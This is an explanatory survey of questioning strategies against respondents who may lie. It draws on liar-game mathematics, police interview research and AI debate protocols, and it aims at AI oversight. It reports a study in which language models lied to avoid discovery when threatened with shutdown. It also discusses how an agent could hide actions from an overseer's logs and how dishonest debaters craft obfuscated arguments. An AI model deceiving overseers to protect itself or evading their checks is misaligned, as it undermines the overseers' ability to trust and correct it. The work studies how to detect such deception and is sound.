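When the respondent may lie in a fixed share of its answers, whether the questioner can succeed depends on how it chooses its questions. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 2008) gives the thresholds for large numbers of items when any yes-or-no question is allowed. A questioner who submits all the questions in advance can succeed only if at most a quarter of the answers may be lies. An adaptive questioner can succeed as long as the share is below a third. If the limit on lies also applies at every point during the game, so that the respondent can't save its lies for the end, the questioner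 can succeed with any share below a half.

A small example shows why the limit is a third. Suppose there are three candidates, 30 questions and at most ten lies. Any useful yes-or-no question sets one candidate against the other two, and the respondent sides with the two, so each answer contradicts only one candidate. The questioner can eliminate one candidate by singling it out in 11 questions, which leaves 19 to decide between the other two. The respondent favours each of these in turn, so one is contradicted ten times, the other nine, and both survive.

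A list of questions that the respondent can read in advance can be easier to exploit than questions chosen in reaction to the answers, as Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004) show in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*. Suppose the questioner has to identify one of eight items by asking about three binary digits, and the respondent may lie twice. If the list asks about a digit only four times, the respondent can answer yes twice and no twice. Two of those answers are lies whichever value the digit has, so the questioner can't tell which value is correct. The list therefore has to ask about every digit five times, for a total of 15 questions. An adaptive questioner can ask about each digit three times and repeat only the questions whose answers disagreed, which takes at most 11 questions.

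The number of questions needed also rises steeply as the share of lies approaches the limit. For finding one number among about a million, Dhagat and colleagues give a strategy that is guaranteed to work with 59 questions if at most 10% of the answers are lies, and with 410 if at most 30% are. The strategy asks only whether the number begins with particular digits, so one with cleverer questions might need fewer. All these results assume that the questioner knows the maximum amount of lying. An overseer usually doesn't, and a model that lies whenever it helps can make every answer worthless unless the overseer can check the answers against something else.

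### What AI models have done

Language models sometimes lie to avoid discovery in a guessing game. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models secretly choose an object from a list of three to five, such as pen, pencil and marker. After some general questions, the researchers made a copy of the conversation for each object that still fitted the model's answers. In each copy, they asked whether the model had chosen a different one of these objects. A model that kept to its choice would say yes in exactly one copy, so they counted a no in every copy as deception.

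| Model | No threat | Told that discovery means losing | Told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The two models that lied did so almost only when the prompt threatened shutdown. The researchers had fixed the questions in advance, and the models needed only to deny whatever object came up. The experiment shows that some models will give false answers under pressure, but it doesn't test whether they can predict a questioner's rule and exploit it. Marioriyad and colleagues also infer deception from contradictions between copies, but a model that changed its choice from one copy to another would produce the same contradictions.

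Their method does show that an overseer who can copy an AI's conversations has an advantage over a police interviewer, because the overseer can ask several follow-up questions from the same point without one answer influencing the others. The copies couldn't see each other's answers, so a model couldn't adjust a later denial to fit an earlier one.

There is less evidence for the other exploits. The AuditBench models deny their hidden behaviours much as innocent models would, but Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to do so. In experiments, models instructed to argue for false claims can mislead a judge, but these experiments don't isolate the effect of the judge's rule for choosing questions. Hiding in the places the questioner checks last and steering its follow-ups remain theoretical for AI models, although, as theorised, neither requires abilities that current models obviously lack.

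### Questions that are hard to game

If a respondent exploits patterns, the questioner can try to make the patterns hard to find. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) studies a questioner who can't verify any answer but commits in advance to accepting certain combinations of answers. Honest respondents tell the truth, while dishonest ones look for regularities in the accepted combinations and then guess among the combinations that fit those regularities.

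In one example, the questioner wants to accept scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If it asks about each field directly, a dishonest respondent who can spot how one answer determines another will notice that accepted scholars who say no to one field always say yes to the other two, which is enough to cheat successfully every time.

The questioner could instead ask whether the scholar knows three books: one about law and economics, one about law and history, and one about economics and history. In the example, scholars know a book exactly when they are interested in both its fields. Those with two of the interests therefore know one book, those with all three know all three, and everyone else knows none. An accepted set of answers has exactly one yes or three. No single answer now determines another, so the same respondent has to guess among eight combinations,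 four of which are acceptable, and its chance of success falls to one half. Four more questions, each of which would get a yes from only one of the four accepted types of scholar, reduce that chance to one third.

Extra questions don't always help. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a three-question form that this kind of respondent can cheat 75% of the time. Adding a fourth question raises the figure to 80% because the new answers introduce new regularities.

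Their main result is that if the respondent can detect only dependencies up to a fixed complexity, a questioner with enough acceptable types can make the chance of successful cheating almost zero. But in the example with the books, a respondent who can see how two answers together determine the third can always cheat successfully. In general, if there are $n$ acceptable types, a respondent who can detect how $n - 1$ answers together determine another can cheat on any questionnaire.

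This is a poor basis for overseeing a capable model. The result depends on the respondent being worse at finding patterns than the questioner is at hiding them, and being unable to copy a complete set of accepted answers. A model that has seen transcripts of earlier audits might be able to find the patterns and copy the answers. Complex questions may still help against weaker models, or when each audit uses new questions.

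### Committing to a rule

Randomness protects the questioner regardless of the respondent's limits. In the example with the three items, the questioner could announce that each opening has a probability of one third without helping the hider. Only the actual draw has to stay secret. This holds for any finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, by a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. Abdulsamad and colleagues likewise assume that their adversary knows the probabilities but not which experiment the questioner will draw.

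A secret but deterministic rule is less secure than a random one, because a respondent may learn it from repeated questioning or during training. The questioner must also follow its random rule even when another question looks more useful, or the respondent can influence the choice by changing what looks useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that the bound on a check's chance of passing a false claim hold after every possible conversation.

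Commitment also matters for deciding when to stop questioning. The scoring rule of Michael and colleagues deducts 0.05 bits for each additional round. A greedy judge who is 99.5% sure of a claim will stop, because even a perfect check would gain only about 0.045 bits on average. A respondent who knows this can build trust with true answers and then lie. If the overseer commits to a perfect check of one claim in ten, chosen at random however confident the overseer is, the respondent can't avoid checks by building trust. A single late lie would still go undetected 90% of the time, but 20 would all go undetected only about 12% of the time.

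## What does research on police interviews show about the order of questions?

Suspects in police interviews often have something to hide and can adjust each answer to what the interviewer seems to know. Psychologists study this by asking volunteers to commit a mock crime and then convince an interviewer that they are innocent. These are some of the few experiments that test planned questioning on people who are trying to deceive the questioner. None involves AI models, so they apply to AI oversight only by analogy.

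### Withholding the evidence

The best-studied plan is the Strategic Use of Evidence technique. It applies when the interviewer already holds some evidence, for example that a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of the crime. As Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, describes it, the interview has four steps:

1. Before the interview, the interviewer picks out the evidence that could incriminate the suspect and plans questions about it.
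2. The suspect gives a free account of the day. The interviewer reveals nothing.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions about the subject of the evidence, still without revealing it: whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether the suspect used it that day, and where they drove.
4. The interviewer discloses the evidence and compares it with what the suspect has said.

The third step can also close off innocent explanations. A suspect who has said they drove the car themselves all day can't later explain the sighting by saying a friend had borrowed it.

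The technique relies on guilty and innocent suspects behaving differently when they don't know what evidence the interviewer has. Guilty suspects tend to omit or deny incriminating details. Innocent suspects usually mention them, because they believe they have nothing to hide. If the interviewer shows the evidence first, guilty suspects can fit their story to it, and the difference disappears.

A made-up example shows how much information an interviewer can lose by showing the evidence first. Suppose the suspect was at the scene, and the interviewer thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. An innocent suspect would admit having been there 90% of the time, and a guilty one who doesn't know about the evidence 40% of the time. Asking "Were you there?" then gives an expected 0.21 bits of information about guilt, and a denial multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the interviewer shows the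 evidence first, and guilty suspects then also admit it 90% of the time, the answer gives no information about guilt.

The technique is planned questioning because the early questions are useful mainly for the comparison at the end. Knowing whether someone owns a car is almost no help in judging whether they committed a crime. An interviewer who wanted the quickest reaction would open with the evidence, and many do. Hartwig cites Richard Leo's study of 182 American interrogations, which typically opened this way. Disclosing the evidence early makes later questions useless, and the interviewer can't take it back, whereas in the earlier example with the four servers, a question that was useless in itself made a later one valuable.

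### Late against early disclosure

Experienced detectives do little better than chance at judging suspects when they question them in their own way. In Hartwig's first experiment, 30 officers with an average of almost 22 years in the police each interviewed a student who had or hadn't taken part in a mock drug deal. They judged 56.7% of the suspects correctly, and were exactly as accurate when they watched a recording of a colleague's interview. The interviews varied widely in the number and type of questions.

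The second experiment varied when interviewers disclosed the evidence. Some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others touched the same briefcase during an innocent errand, so a witness report and fingerprints implicated everyone. The interviewers revealed this evidence at either the beginning or the end of the interview, and other students watched the recordings. Observers who saw late disclosure judged 61.7% of the suspects correctly, compared with 42.9% for those who saw early disclosure.

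These percentages correspond to 37 of 60 judgements and 24 of 56. Part of the difference is due to the second group doing worse than chance. Someone guessing at random would also get at least 37 of 60 right about 5% of the time. Late disclosure helped more with liars than with truth-tellers. In a slightly larger version of the sample, observers recognised 67.6% of the lies but only 53.8% of the true statements.

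In the third experiment, half of 82 police trainees received about three hours of training in the technique, and each trainee then interviewed one suspect. The trained group correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 85.4% of interviews (35 of 41), compared with 56.1% (23 of 41) for the untrained group. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth-tellers' statements fit the evidence equally well whichever group questioned them.

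The trained interviewers differed from the untrained ones in two ways. They asked questions designed to make liars contradict the evidence, and the more a suspect contradicted it, the more likely they were to judge that the suspect was lying, although their training included no information about signs of lying. Untrained interviewers showed no significant link between contradictions and judgements. The order of questions may therefore not explain the whole gain of 29 percentage points. The second experiment is a better test of order alone because its observers had no training, and its result was much weaker.

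### Late or gradual disclosure

An interviewer can also release the evidence piece by piece. *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 195 mock suspects, some guilty of a theft and some innocent. Interviewers revealed the evidence early, late, or in steps of increasing strength and precision. In the briefcase case, the interviewer might first mention a report that someone saw the suspect in the area, then a witness who saw them in the shop, and finally the fingerprints. Late disclosure produced a larger difference between guilty and innocent suspects than early disclosure, and disclosure in steps produced the largest. The difference under stepwise disclosure was large mainly because innocent suspects' statements fitted the evidence unusually well. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence hardly more often than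 under early disclosure, which was somewhat unexpected.

A British group has found that gradual disclosure of evidence helps observers detect lies, but late disclosure doesn't. In its version, Tactical Use of Evidence, suspects again start with a free account. The interviewer then takes up one piece of evidence at a time, asks for an explanation, challenges or accepts it, and moves on. In *Improving Professional Observers' Veracity Judgements by Tactical Interviewing* (Sandham, Dando and colleagues, 2020), 151 volunteers played a computer game. Some built part of an Olympic stadium, while others secretly prepared to blow it up. All had to convince an interviewer that they were builders. Thirty police officers, untrained in either technique, then each watched 12 of the interviews and judged who was lying. Their overall accuracy was 68% after gradual disclosure, 51% after late disclosure and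 48% after early disclosure.

Sandham and colleagues also summarize two earlier studies with similar results. The table gives the share of liars and of truth-tellers that the judges identified correctly:

| Judges | Gradual disclosure | Late disclosure | Early disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police interviewers trained in each technique | 67% and 74% | 54% and 42% | 53% and 47% |
| Members of the public watching recordings | 66% and 76% | 54% and 44% | 50% and 48% |
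| Untrained police officers watching recordings | 67% and 70% | 59% and 41% | 50% and 45% |

Late disclosure did worst with truth-tellers. Sandham and colleagues suggest that presenting a lot of evidence at the end gives honest suspects no good opportunity to explain themselves, and that interviewers struggle to keep the whole story and all the evidence in mind until then. Their interviewer had about 12 pieces of evidence per suspect, while the briefcase experiment used only a witness report and fingerprints. Late disclosure may work less well when there is more evidence to disclose.

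The British results also have weaknesses. The last two rows of the table appear to draw on the same set of recorded interviews, so they aren't independent confirmations. The figures for the police officers contain an error. Each officer watched two liars and two truth-tellers per technique, so the highest possible score for each group was two, but the paper reports averages above three for both groups after gradual disclosure.

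*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) combines the available experiments and finds that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when interviewers disclose it late or gradually than when they disclose it early. It also warns of small-study effects, meaning that smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits. This can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished, which makes the average overstate the true benefit. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, and it remains unclear whether late or gradual disclosure works better.

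Interviewers can't rely on their own impressions to make that choice. The officers in the British study were most confident after early disclosure, where they were right 48% of the time. Schell Leugers (2026) surveyed police in several European countries and found that investigators in every country except Norway significantly overestimated how well they detect lies.

### Which contradictions reveal a lie

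Late disclosure is useful only if contradictions are a sign of lying. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* tests this with four meta-analyses covering 52 studies and about 4,370 participants. It measures each difference between liars and truth-tellers by Hedges' *g*, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, *g* also gives the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller:

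| What the questioner compares | *g* | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| A statement with independent evidence | 1.38 | 84% |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 (not significant) | 51% |

Comparing a suspect's account with the evidence is the only method that separates liars from honest people well, and it works best when the interviewer discloses the evidence late or gradually. Asking a suspect to repeat the story reveals almost nothing, because liars can stick to a rehearsed account and honest people forget some details and remember others between tellings.

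Interviewers who have no evidence can try asking questions that liars haven't prepared for. In Hartwig's interviews, 60.5% of liars had planned a strategy in advance, compared with 37.5% of truth-tellers. In *Outsmarting the liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people separately about a lunch they said they had eaten together. The interviewer first asked what they did in the restaurant, which liars could expect, then asked unexpected questions about where things stood and in what order events happened, and had each person draw the restaurant. Answers to the expected questions didn't distinguish the lying pairs from the honest ones, but up to 80% of pairs could be classified correctly by how well their answers to the unexpected questions agreed, especially their drawings.

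This also takes planning, because the interviewer has to work out beforehand what a liar will have prepared. But it can fail if the liar has visited the restaurant on another day and can draw it from memory. The table's average result for groups is also much less encouraging, though it covers many kinds of questions, including ones that liars would have expected.

### Cross-examination in court

Trial lawyers follow a similar order when they confront a witness with an earlier statement. American advocacy courses teach it as "commit, credit, confront". The lawyer first gets the witness to repeat today's testimony clearly, then establishes that the witness made the earlier statement carefully, while the events were fresh in memory, and finally reads that statement aloud. A witness who heard the earlier statement first could adjust the testimony or prepare an explanation.

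The legal rule on this order has changed. In 1820, English judges held that a cross-examiner must show witnesses their own written statement before asking about its contents. Critics objected that showing the statement first warned dishonest witnesses. Parliament abolished the requirement in 1854, and the US Federal Rules of Evidence later did the same.

Support for the practice comes mostly from lawyers' experience, and the research on consistency supports only part of it. If the lawyer confronts the witness with independent evidence, such as a recording or a bank record, the situation resembles the police experiments. But if the lawyer uses only the witness's own earlier account, the contradiction is a kind that barely distinguishes liars from truth-tellers. It may still sway a jury, because many people believe that inconsistency is a sign of lying. A tactic can therefore win cases without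 making verdicts more accurate. (Cross-examination of AI debaters also compares one answer with another, but there the questioner can erase the respondent's memory of the first.)

### Suspects who expect the technique

A suspect who knows the technique can admit everything the interviewer might be able to prove. In the briefcase experiment, a thief could say they had visited the shop and touched the briefcase, as an innocent customer might. Evidence that fits both guilt and innocence would then not contradict the statement.

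In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), researchers told some mock suspects beforehand which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Guilty suspects who were told this planned differently and volunteered more than those who were not, but the change was fairly small, and overall they remained less open than innocent suspects. In *How Awareness of Possible Evidence Induces Forthcoming Counter-Interrogation Strategies* (2014), guilty suspects who received a vaguer warning, that surveillance cameras might have recorded them, became either extremely open or extremely withholding.

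Suspects may also work out the method during the interview. In May, Granhag and Tekin's *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* (2017), interviewers asked about one part of a mock crime, revealed the evidence on it, and then did the same for a second part. Each round had three pieces of evidence, and guilty suspects contradicted an average of about 1.4 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. The drop may mean that they had learned to expect evidence behind the questions, although contradictions also fell slightly when the interviewer had disclosed all the evidence at the start.

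Most of these volunteers had little practice at lying to an interviewer and faced no real punishment, so their modest use of countermeasures is weak evidence of what an experienced and well-informed liar would do.

### Using evidence to obtain new information

A guilty suspect who becomes more open is harder to catch in a contradiction but gives away more facts. Later research has aimed for this openness. The interviewer first asks about parts of the crime they have evidence about, reveals where the suspect's answers contradict that evidence, and then asks about a part they have no evidence about. By then, the suspect may believe that the interviewer knows about that part too, and that denying it would only look worse. Tekin and colleagues (2015), in *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions from guilty suspects*, introduced a confrontational version of this technique and obtained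 more new information than by disclosing the evidence early.

May and colleagues compared this version with a gentler one. All 88 participants were guilty. They collected a locker code from an accomplice, took a bag from a library locker, and then picked up a phone, a small box and some building plans and hid them outside. The interviewers had evidence only about the accomplice and the locker, and lacked eleven pieces of information about what participants did after taking the bag.

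| Interview | Contradictions with the evidence (out of 6) | New information (out of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | 1.13 | 3.79 |
| Questions first, then confrontation | 2.37 | 4.20 |
| Questions first, then a chance to explain | 2.34 | 5.59 |

Asking before disclosing doubled the number of contradictions in both the gentle and confrontational versions. Only the gentle version produced significantly more new information than early disclosure, but it also had a friendlier introduction, so the difference could reflect tone, order or both. The confrontational version is a somewhat better test of order because it used the same businesslike introduction as early disclosure. Its advantage in new information was small and not significant.

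The evidence is also incomplete for the supposed mechanism, that suspects reveal more because they overestimate what the interviewer knows. By the end of the interview, suspects questioned before disclosure thought the interviewer knew an average of 3.85 of the 11 unknown facts, compared with 1.90 for suspects given early disclosure. But this difference appeared mainly during the last part, when the interviewer was already asking about those facts. May and colleagues also found no significant link in any group between overestimating the interviewer's knowledge and revealing more.

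The Shift-of-Strategy approach develops the gentler method. The interviewer points out each discrepancy without accusing the suspect, so that withholding information comes to seem a poor way to appear innocent. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (Luke and Granhag, 2023) tested two versions on 300 mock suspects. In the version where the interviewer responded to every discrepancy immediately, suspects revealed more new information than those questioned directly without any evidence. *Advancing the Shift-of-Strategy approach* (Nyström, Luke and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 300 more people, longer interviews and a more complex crime. Suspects interviewed with the standard version revealed more than those questioned directly, by 0.49 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen suspect from the first group had roughly a 64% chance of revealing more than one from the second.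 Adding a strategic summary of the suspect's statement brought no further benefit.

Three smaller experiments tested the method's limits. *Addressing Unanswered Questions About the Shift of Strategy Approach* (Nyström, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) found that the method had little effect when the interviewer started with little evidence. Innocent suspects were open whichever method the interviewer used, so this one didn't appear to harm them.

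Teaching the Shift-of-Strategy approach to others has been harder. In *Changing the Game*, Nyström (2025) reports an experiment in which 31 novice interviewers questioned 125 mock suspects. All had basic interview training, and some also learned the approach. This extra training led suspects to confirm more of what the interviewer already knew, but made no significant difference to how much new information they disclosed. A plan that works when scripted by a researcher may therefore be less effective when an ordinary questioner carries it out.

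### From suspects to AI models

The case for careful timing rests largely on police interviewers getting only one first interview with a suspect. Once suspects have seen the evidence, nobody can find out what they would have said without it. An overseer who can copy an AI model's conversation can show the evidence to one copy, withhold it from another and compare the answers. The overseer can also try several orders of questions, so a bad opening wastes some computing time but doesn't use up the only chance. This works as long as the copies don't share a memory and the model hasn't been trained on transcripts of earlier attempts.

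Suspects questioned separately have to agree on a story beforehand, but two copies of a model may independently invent the same story because they started out identical. Honest copies can also disagree, so an overseer would need to know how often honest models contradict themselves on similar questions before treating disagreement as evidence of lying.

The police technique also depends on innocent respondents answering accurately. An innocent customer generally remembers touching a briefcase an hour ago. A model that has no record of an earlier session may produce a plausible but false description of it, which would contradict the logs just as a lie would. In people, lying can alter what they later remember of the truth, as Dianiska and Meissner (2023) note in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*. A model that can reread the whole conversation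 may not have this problem.

Theories about the mental effort of lying may not carry over to AI models either. In Hartwig's third experiment, liars found interviews with trained questioners more demanding than truth-tellers did, and many researchers expect such effort to produce mistakes. A model that can reread the full transcript and reason before each answer might easily keep a false story consistent.

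There is also no general reason to expect an innocent model to be open. Psychologists attribute innocent suspects' openness partly to a belief that the world is just. Wyler, Liebrenz and Oswald (2025) point out in *Do Black and White Innocent Mock Suspects Differ* that this belief is weaker among Black people than among white people, so even innocent humans may not all be equally open. A model's openness depends on its training, which may have taught it to deny any wrongdoing or to agree with whatever evidence the questioner presents.

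Part of the technique's benefit does not depend on psychology. Suppose an AI agent wants to hide ten actions, and each has an independent 30% chance of appearing in the overseer's records. If the overseer shows its records first, the agent can admit those actions, deny the rest and never contradict the evidence. If the overseer asks first, an agent that denies all ten actions avoids contradiction only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time. Denying just three still leads to a contradiction about two times in three. To be safe, the agent has to admit actions that the overseer knew nothing about. This advantage requires that the agent not know which actions leave a record, but a coding agent that can read its own logging settings may know this better than the overseer does.

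## How do debate and cross-examination protocols decide what to question next?

A human who questions a capable AI system has to plan the questions alone. In debate, a second AI system does much of this planning by searching the first system's argument for a false step and directing the judge to it. How well this works depends on which false steps the second system can find. Most research on this is mathematical and concerns idealized debaters, so it is evidence about what a protocol could achieve, not about how current models behave.

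### One path through an argument

Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six. The judge can add, and can check whether a number is prime, but has time to check only one. Irving and colleagues describe a debate that settles claims of this kind. Alice divides her total between the two halves of the range, her opponent Bob picks a half to dispute, and Alice divides again:

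| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and declares Bob the winner. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so Alice has to lie about at least one half in every round, and Bob keeps choosing a half with a false count until only one number is left for the judge to check. Checking one number at random would have exposed her only one time in 16. With a million numbers, Bob needs about 20 choices and the judge still checks only one.

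Bob disputes any half whose count differs from the true one, so he doesn't need to simulate Alice's later answers. This looks like greedy questioning, although to know the true count for a range, he must already have worked out everything inside it. The judge can't choose this way, because both halves look equally doubtful to someone who hasn't counted the primes.

In general, let $H$ be the judge's decision procedure, which returns 1 for yes. In a debate of two moves about a question $q$, Alice wins under best play if

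$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In other words, she has a move $x$ that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating moves. Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE when the number of moves is polynomial in the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, so it leaves out planning errors and the computation that planning requires.

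The opponent can also ask questions that no human would think of. In amplification, a related method, a model learns to break a question into subquestions by imitating humans. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can work even when humans can't find a strong enough subquestion. Debate loses this advantage if amplification also trains its questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

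"AI Safety via Debate" tested a small version of debate on images of handwritten digits. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The players couldn't lie about a pixel's value, but they could choose which pixel to reveal, and they did so by tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations per move.

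| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, committing the liar to one digit in advance added 25.5 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, more than twice the gain from replacing random pixels with chosen ones. With six pixels, the two gains were about equal. Part of the gain from commitment came from narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two. The experiment didn't include players who picked pixels greedily, so it doesn't show how much the lookahead contributed.

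### Questioning a copy

In a natural-language debate, a debater can keep the wording of a claim but change what it means. Suppose a debater argues that a program is ready for release because (1) it passed the tests, and (2) a program that passes the tests is ready. "The tests" could mean 40 quick tests, which the program did pass, or a full set of 200, most of which nobody ran. The debater can say it meant the quick tests if the opponent disputes (1), and the full set if the opponent disputes (2).

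Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how cross-examination deals with this. The protocol saves a copy of the debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which step the debate went on to examine. Here the opponent asks the copy which tests it means, then disputes the second step if the answer is the quick tests, or the first step if the answer is the full set. The answer may reveal nothing about whether the program is ready, but it shows the opponent where to look next, as the answer about the servers did in the earlier example.

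A debater might try to avoid committing to one of two meanings by answering at random. The opponent can then question several copies of the debater and show the judge any contradiction. If each copy independently picks either meaning with equal probability, five copies all agree only about 6% of the time. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano instead used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

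Cross-examination stops a debater from adapting its answers to what happened after it made the statement, but it doesn't stop lies the debater could prepare beforehand. If the agent in the server example could foresee the follow-up question from the start, every copy could name the same wrong server.

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano therefore had both sides list their claims and objections, then picked one disputed claim as the subject of the next round. One way to pick it is to have each debater propose a claim and choose between the two at random. But a dishonest debater can keep proposing the same harmless claim, which stalls the debate whenever that claim is chosen.

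Their remedy is to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next claim. After each round, both debaters state whether they would accept this deduction to continue. If only one is willing, it chooses the next claim. If both are, a random draw decides which of them chooses, and if neither is, the debate ends. Each debater then has to weigh the expected benefit of another question against the lost score, much like the judges who lost 0.05 bits for every extra round.

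In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. A debater can question copies of its opponent about single details of an argument far too long to write out. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the one detail that matters.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A real opponent may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters are in this position. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. The opponent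 knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which one would require progress on factoring the number, which would take far too long with any published method.

They also give a general construction using logic. Let $F$ be a false conclusion, and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be unrelated statements that both debaters think have an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater supports $F$ with two claims: "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Together they do imply $F$. Exactly one is false, but which one depends on whether $A$ is true. The debater then supports the first claim with two claims about $B$, and the second with two claims about $C$. This makes four steps, only one of which is false:

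| If the truth is | the only false step is |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

Each case has a probability of one in four, so every step is 75% likely to be true. After ten rounds of division, there are 1,024 steps, and each has a one-in-1,024 chance of being the false one.

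Disputing the most doubtful step doesn't work when all the steps in an argument are equally doubtful. Lookahead doesn't help either, since every order of checking has the same chance of finding the flaw. A judge who thinks the argument equally likely to be honest or obfuscated gains about 0.0005 bits from checking one step. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, if there is one, the judge would have to check 512 steps, half of the total.

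The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent finds no error, because an honest argument can lead to the same exchange, in which one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, since a search for factors looks very different from a proof that a test works. They are more worried about arguments in ordinary language.

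They found such arguments in debates between humans about physics problems, judged by people who had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew little physics. The dishonest debater chose a relevant subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. The debater then argued that the subclaim was true and implied the answer, and repeated these steps for each new claim. After enough repetitions, the debater was either defending something true or had enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

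As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long, and in two examples, less than half of the argument already contained 20 to 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable. These debates show that people can construct such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano don't report how often dishonest debaters won with them, and didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

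Small differences in confidence also cause problems for scoring. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano recommend scoring the stated probabilities instead. With the logarithmic rule used earlier, the honest debater would score 0.12 bits higher on average. This rule rewards honest uncertainty but doesn't help anyone find the flaw.

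They concluded that an overseer can trust a long argument only if random checks would be enough to find its flaws, either because the argument is not too long or because it would take many errors to make the conclusion false.

### Writing out every step

One approach is to require the full argument before any questioning. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the second points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent finds the error by carrying out all the steps itself and comparing the results. This takes about as much work as solving the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The opponent doesn't need to plan its questions ahead, because the first debater can no longer hide a flaw in details it hasn't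 written down.

The theorem assumes that a complete argument exists, that it is short enough to write out, and that the debaters can predict how a human would judge each step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the argument may be too long because an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation that would take too many steps to write out in a form a human can judge. Barnes and Christiano had also noted that if both debaters can write out their whole arguments, a model trained to imitate the judge could check every step without a debate. Debate's remaining advantage in that case is that an actual human judges the decisive step.

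Human judgements also vary, so a debate that relies on them involves chance. Irving and colleagues warned that when a process involves chance, a dishonest debater could choose each outcome so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by having both sides determine each random outcome. A copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the fractional part. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is random and independent of the other.

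The first debater also states a probability for each judgement. Suppose it is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and claims a 75% chance that a human would find one study seriously flawed. If the opponent objects, the judge asks human raters about that study. The first debater wins if close to 75% of them find it seriously flawed.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a limit $K$ on how sensitive the conclusion is:

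$$\text{change in the probability of the conclusion} < K \times \text{largest change in any one judgement}$$

The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, whatever the length of the argument. But for an argument of $T$ steps, $K$ can be as large as roughly $T$, and the protocol saves human effort only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol needs about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step under the constants in the proof. A version that needs fewer may be possible, since the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows rather than a practical procedure.

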